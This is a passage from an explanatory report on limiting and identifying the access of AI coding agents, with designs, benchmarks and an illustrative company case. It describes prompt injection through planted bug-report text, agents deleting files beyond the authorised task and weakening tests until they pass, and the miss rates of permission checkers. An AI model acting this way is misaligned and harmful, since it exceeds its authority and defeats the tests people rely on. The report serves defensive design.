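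where o is the description, r is the random value, the label marks the purpose of the signature, and H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if its input does. The step that produces the signature also releases a key that the custodian needs to unlock the token. Somebody who stole the custodian's stored files would therefore still need Dana's passkey.

The protection depends on a complete description of the operation. If the description named the branch but left out the commit's contents, the agent could get approval for one change and push another. The protection also depends on Dana's judgment because, as Yu and colleagues admit, SUDP carries out a dangerous operation if she approves it.

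In Yu and colleagues' reference version, a call took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary call. The test used a simulated authenticator, so it left out the time a person takes to read and decide, which is nearly all of the delay in practice. To reduce that time, users can sign a standing grant that permits repeated operations until an expiry date. A standing grant for "any query on the customer database" would bring back most of the broker's problem, though the agent still couldn't copy the password.

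### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a design that combines several of these measures. It replaces stored tokens with a separate key for each service, which the laptop's security chip holds and never releases. A background program called the Agent Authenticator uses the keys on the agent's behalf. It runs outside the agent's account or sandbox, so an agent misled by text it reads cannot switch it off.

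In this design, the user signs a mandate with a passkey before the agent can do anything. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Dana's mandate might allow reading and writing in the billing repository until 15:00 and require approval for merging. It wouldn't include the database or the package registry.

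When the agent contacts a service, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model cannot supply a false one. A signature meant for the code host is therefore useless at an attacker's site. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs or refuses. For an action that needs approval, it sends a summary to Dana's phone, and her approval covers only that action. The service checks all of this and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

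If the agent starts a second agent, the second agent's mandate must be a subset of the first agent's. This would solve the problem, which South left open, of narrowing access each time one agent starts another. The mandate also names the agent's key and the person who signed it, so the design provides identification as well as limits.

Nobody has fully built the Agent Authenticator. Ganesan reports no measurements of its speed or usability, and judges from the incident reports alone that it would have blocked or contained five known attacks. Even in a finished version, malicious code in the user's account might impersonate the agent, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. Many services also won't support the design at first, and for those the authenticator may fall back on a broker with ordinary tokens.

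### Who decides what a task needs

Somebody has to choose the limits that all of these designs enforce. Dana knows what she wants but may not know which files and services the repair involves, and administrators know the systems but not today's task. The agent has the most information about the details, but the limits are meant to restrain it.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) tests whether models can set the limits themselves. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model sees the instruction and the environment and writes a policy that states which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the agent can finish the task under the policy and whether an attack still succeeds.

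Leading models often wrote policies that left out access the task needed while also granting access that was unused or sensitive. A stricter instruction might have been enough if the policies had only been too broad. More reasoning didn't help either. It made each model err more consistently in one direction, with some settling on broad policies that exposed sensitive files and others on tight policies that stopped the work.

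Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list everything it might need, then justify each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested. AuthBench covers files, and the cloud permissions a task needs may be harder or easier to infer. Still, the result is evidence against letting an agent set its own limits without a check.

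The timing of the decision also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design in which the harness sets a ceiling on access for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository, so planted text can't influence the ceiling. But the prediction of what access the task needs then can't use anything the agent finds later.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan determines an agent's permissions using an upper limit for the person's role, a classifier that narrows the permissions to the task, and a list of permissions that no agent may hold together. This seems sensible for a company like Dana's, because administrators can set the role limit and the list in advance, and a mistake by the classifier can't take the agent past either.

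Dana can also help by stating the limits in her request. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the models that review agents' actions in Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. In one set of tests, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 violations (54%) and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%). An explicit statement of what the user authorised improved the checking. In Anthropic's own test, the checker missed far fewer, 17% of 52 overeager actions, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). The two tests used different cases, so neither gives the miss rate in ordinary work. Both rates are high enough that a company shouldn't rely on a checker alone to protect its production database.

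### When the task changes

Access limits that were right at the start of a task can become wrong as the agent works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its access, because it discovers what it needs by looking at intermediate results. For example, when Dana's agent suspects that a column in the customer table was renamed, it has a legitimate reason to ask about the production database, which was outside the original limits.

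It may be best to give the agent less than it requested. The agent needs the column names, which Dana can export without any customer's data. A system that only let her approve or deny the request would make her more likely to grant access to the whole table.

Parkinson and colleagues want access to be elastic, so that an agent can gain permissions during a task, but more consequential permissions are harder to get. For example, a request to read a second repository might be approved automatically, while a request to write to production would go to a person.

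Approvals can also become outdated. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's details change or someone withdraws permission to send it. A good rule from UT Austin lecture slides is that an approval should cover one exact action, with its content, target and time, and should lapse if any of these changes. The system should check again just before acting.

### Approval prompts and consent fatigue

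Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting data, publishing a package or sending information outside the company. If Dana has to approve every command, she will probably stop reading the requests.

Anthropic's finding that users accept 93% of approval prompts doesn't prove much by itself about this consent fatigue, although it is often cited as evidence. Careful readers would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the requests were fine. To judge consent fatigue, we need to know how many of the bad requests people accept, which the overall acceptance rate doesn't show.

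The number of prompts gives more reason to worry. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent that managed a Gmail account. Depending on the user's habits, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, which would be 90 to 300 prompts per 500 requests for one application. A simulated user who followed security advice got a quarter as many prompts from MiniScope as from a system that asked about each API method separately. Broader permission groups therefore reduce interruptions by letting the agent do more without asking. Nobody has yet shown how carefully real people read such prompts. Ganesan leaves the burden of approval on users to later research, as do Yu and colleagues.

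OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting another agent approve requests to leave the sandbox when the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised the action, so staff only need to review the rest. However, those approvals then depend on a model's judgement, which is subject to the kinds of error found in the tests of permission checkers.

A company can often avoid an approval prompt by making the action reversible. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so nobody has to review them when they are requested. For Dana's repair, a token limited to one branch would let the agent work without prompts until the fix is ready to merge, when Sam has to read it anyway.

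### The case for broad access

Developers give agents broad access mainly because it is faster. An agent that can open whatever it needs finishes the job without stopping to wait for someone to grant it more access. Working out permissions for each small repair also takes time, and many companies reasonably doubt that the repair is worth that time.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, while the operating system enforced increasingly strict limits on network connections, files and privileges. Under these limits, the success rate fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and the cost rose by up to 167.3%, with large differences between models.

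The agents in these tests, however, didn't know about the limits, so they presumably wasted effort on actions that could not work. An agent that knew its limits would probably be slowed down less. The tests also restricted things that the tasks may have needed, such as downloading software. Removing Dana's database password wouldn't slow down an agent that is repairing a test, because the repair never uses it. Much of the excess access in full personal credentials is also irrelevant to the task, so a company can remove it without losing speed.

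Where a limit does cost time, the company can compare the cost with the risk. In the illustrative model from "How far one compromise reaches", limiting the agent to one repository reduces the damage within reach from 540 units to 1. Suppose a unit is worth $10,000 and setting up the narrower grant takes five minutes of Dana's time, worth $10. The grant pays for itself if the probability of a compromise during the task is above

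10 ÷ (539 × 10,000), or about 1 in 539,000

The threshold would be much higher for a developer who works on a prototype and has no access to anything valuable, so full access may well be the right choice for them.

A separate machine can also make an agent both faster and safer. If the machine holds no valuable credentials, the agent can install software, delete files and run any program without asking for approval. The company then only has to control the machine's few outside connections.

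### Dana's task under four arrangements

The table returns to Dana's repair, in a case where somebody plants a request for the customer table in the bug report and the agent later deletes files while trying to repair the test. In the limited arrangements, the agent is assumed to run on a machine without Dana's old credentials and to have a token that can't change the build pipeline, which holds a database key. The expected losses use the same illustrative values as before, with a 1% chance of compromise.

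| Arrangement | Planted text asks for the customer table | The agent deletes files | Name in the service's log | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full personal credentials | The agent can copy the table | It can do so in all 40 repositories | Dana | 5.4 |
| Identified but broad | The agent can copy the table, unless the database has a rule against agents | It can do so in all 40 repositories, until someone blocks it | The agent, for Dana | Up to 5.4 |
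| Limited but unidentified | The agent has no access to the table | It can do so in one repository | Dana | 0.01 |
| Identified and limited | The agent has no access to the table | It can do so in one repository | The agent, for Dana | 0.01 |

Limiting the agent's access accounts for nearly all of the reduction in expected loss. If Dana's company can afford only one of the two measures this year, it should probably start with this one, at least for agents that can reach production systems.

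Identifying agents still matters after their access is limited. Suppose the security team discovers the planted text a week later and wants to check everything that agents changed after reading it. If the agents have their own names, the team can search the code host's log for those names. Otherwise it has to examine a week of commits by Dana and everyone else who worked on that bug. The model doesn't include this effort.

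### Harm within the limits

An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. Dana's agent must be able to change the code, so it can weaken the test until it passes and leave the fault in place. In a simple case from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked for a directory of five files to be tidied. The authorised job was to delete two junk files, but three of four agents also deleted a backup that held the only copy of the production credentials. Permission to delete files in that directory would have allowed all three deletions.

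The harm may also spread beyond the repository. If planted text leads the agent to hide a security hole in the repair and Sam approves the change, the company's pipeline will publish the new version to customers without the agent needing the registry token. The figure of one unit for a lost repository does not include this harm. The risk is a good reason to have someone other than the person who started the agent read its changes before they are merged.

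An agent can also cause harm by combining information from separate reads. Suppose the repository's test data lists failed payments by customer number, and the bug tracker lists company names beside the same numbers. The agent may need to read both. If it then names the companies in a public comment explaining the bug, it discloses which customers failed to pay, even though its permissions allowed every read. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested agents for such leaks in 12 realistic tasks with no attacker. The tests checked whether agents considered who would see the information and whether they used more data than they needed.

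Rules about single permissions can't easily prevent this, because no single permission is at fault. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Noyan's list of forbidden combinations would help with known cases. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that records what an agent has done in a session and refuses the action that would complete a forbidden combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a way to look for dangerous combinations in advance, including permissions spread across several agents. All three approaches depend on somebody having recognised the combination as dangerous, and few people would think to list the combination that puts customer numbers in test data.

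It may be easier to control where information can leave. Dana's agent needs to read the test data and the bug tracker many times during the repair, but it needs to post at most one public comment. If the agent can't post the comment until Dana has read it, she has one short text to check, and she may recognise the customers' names.
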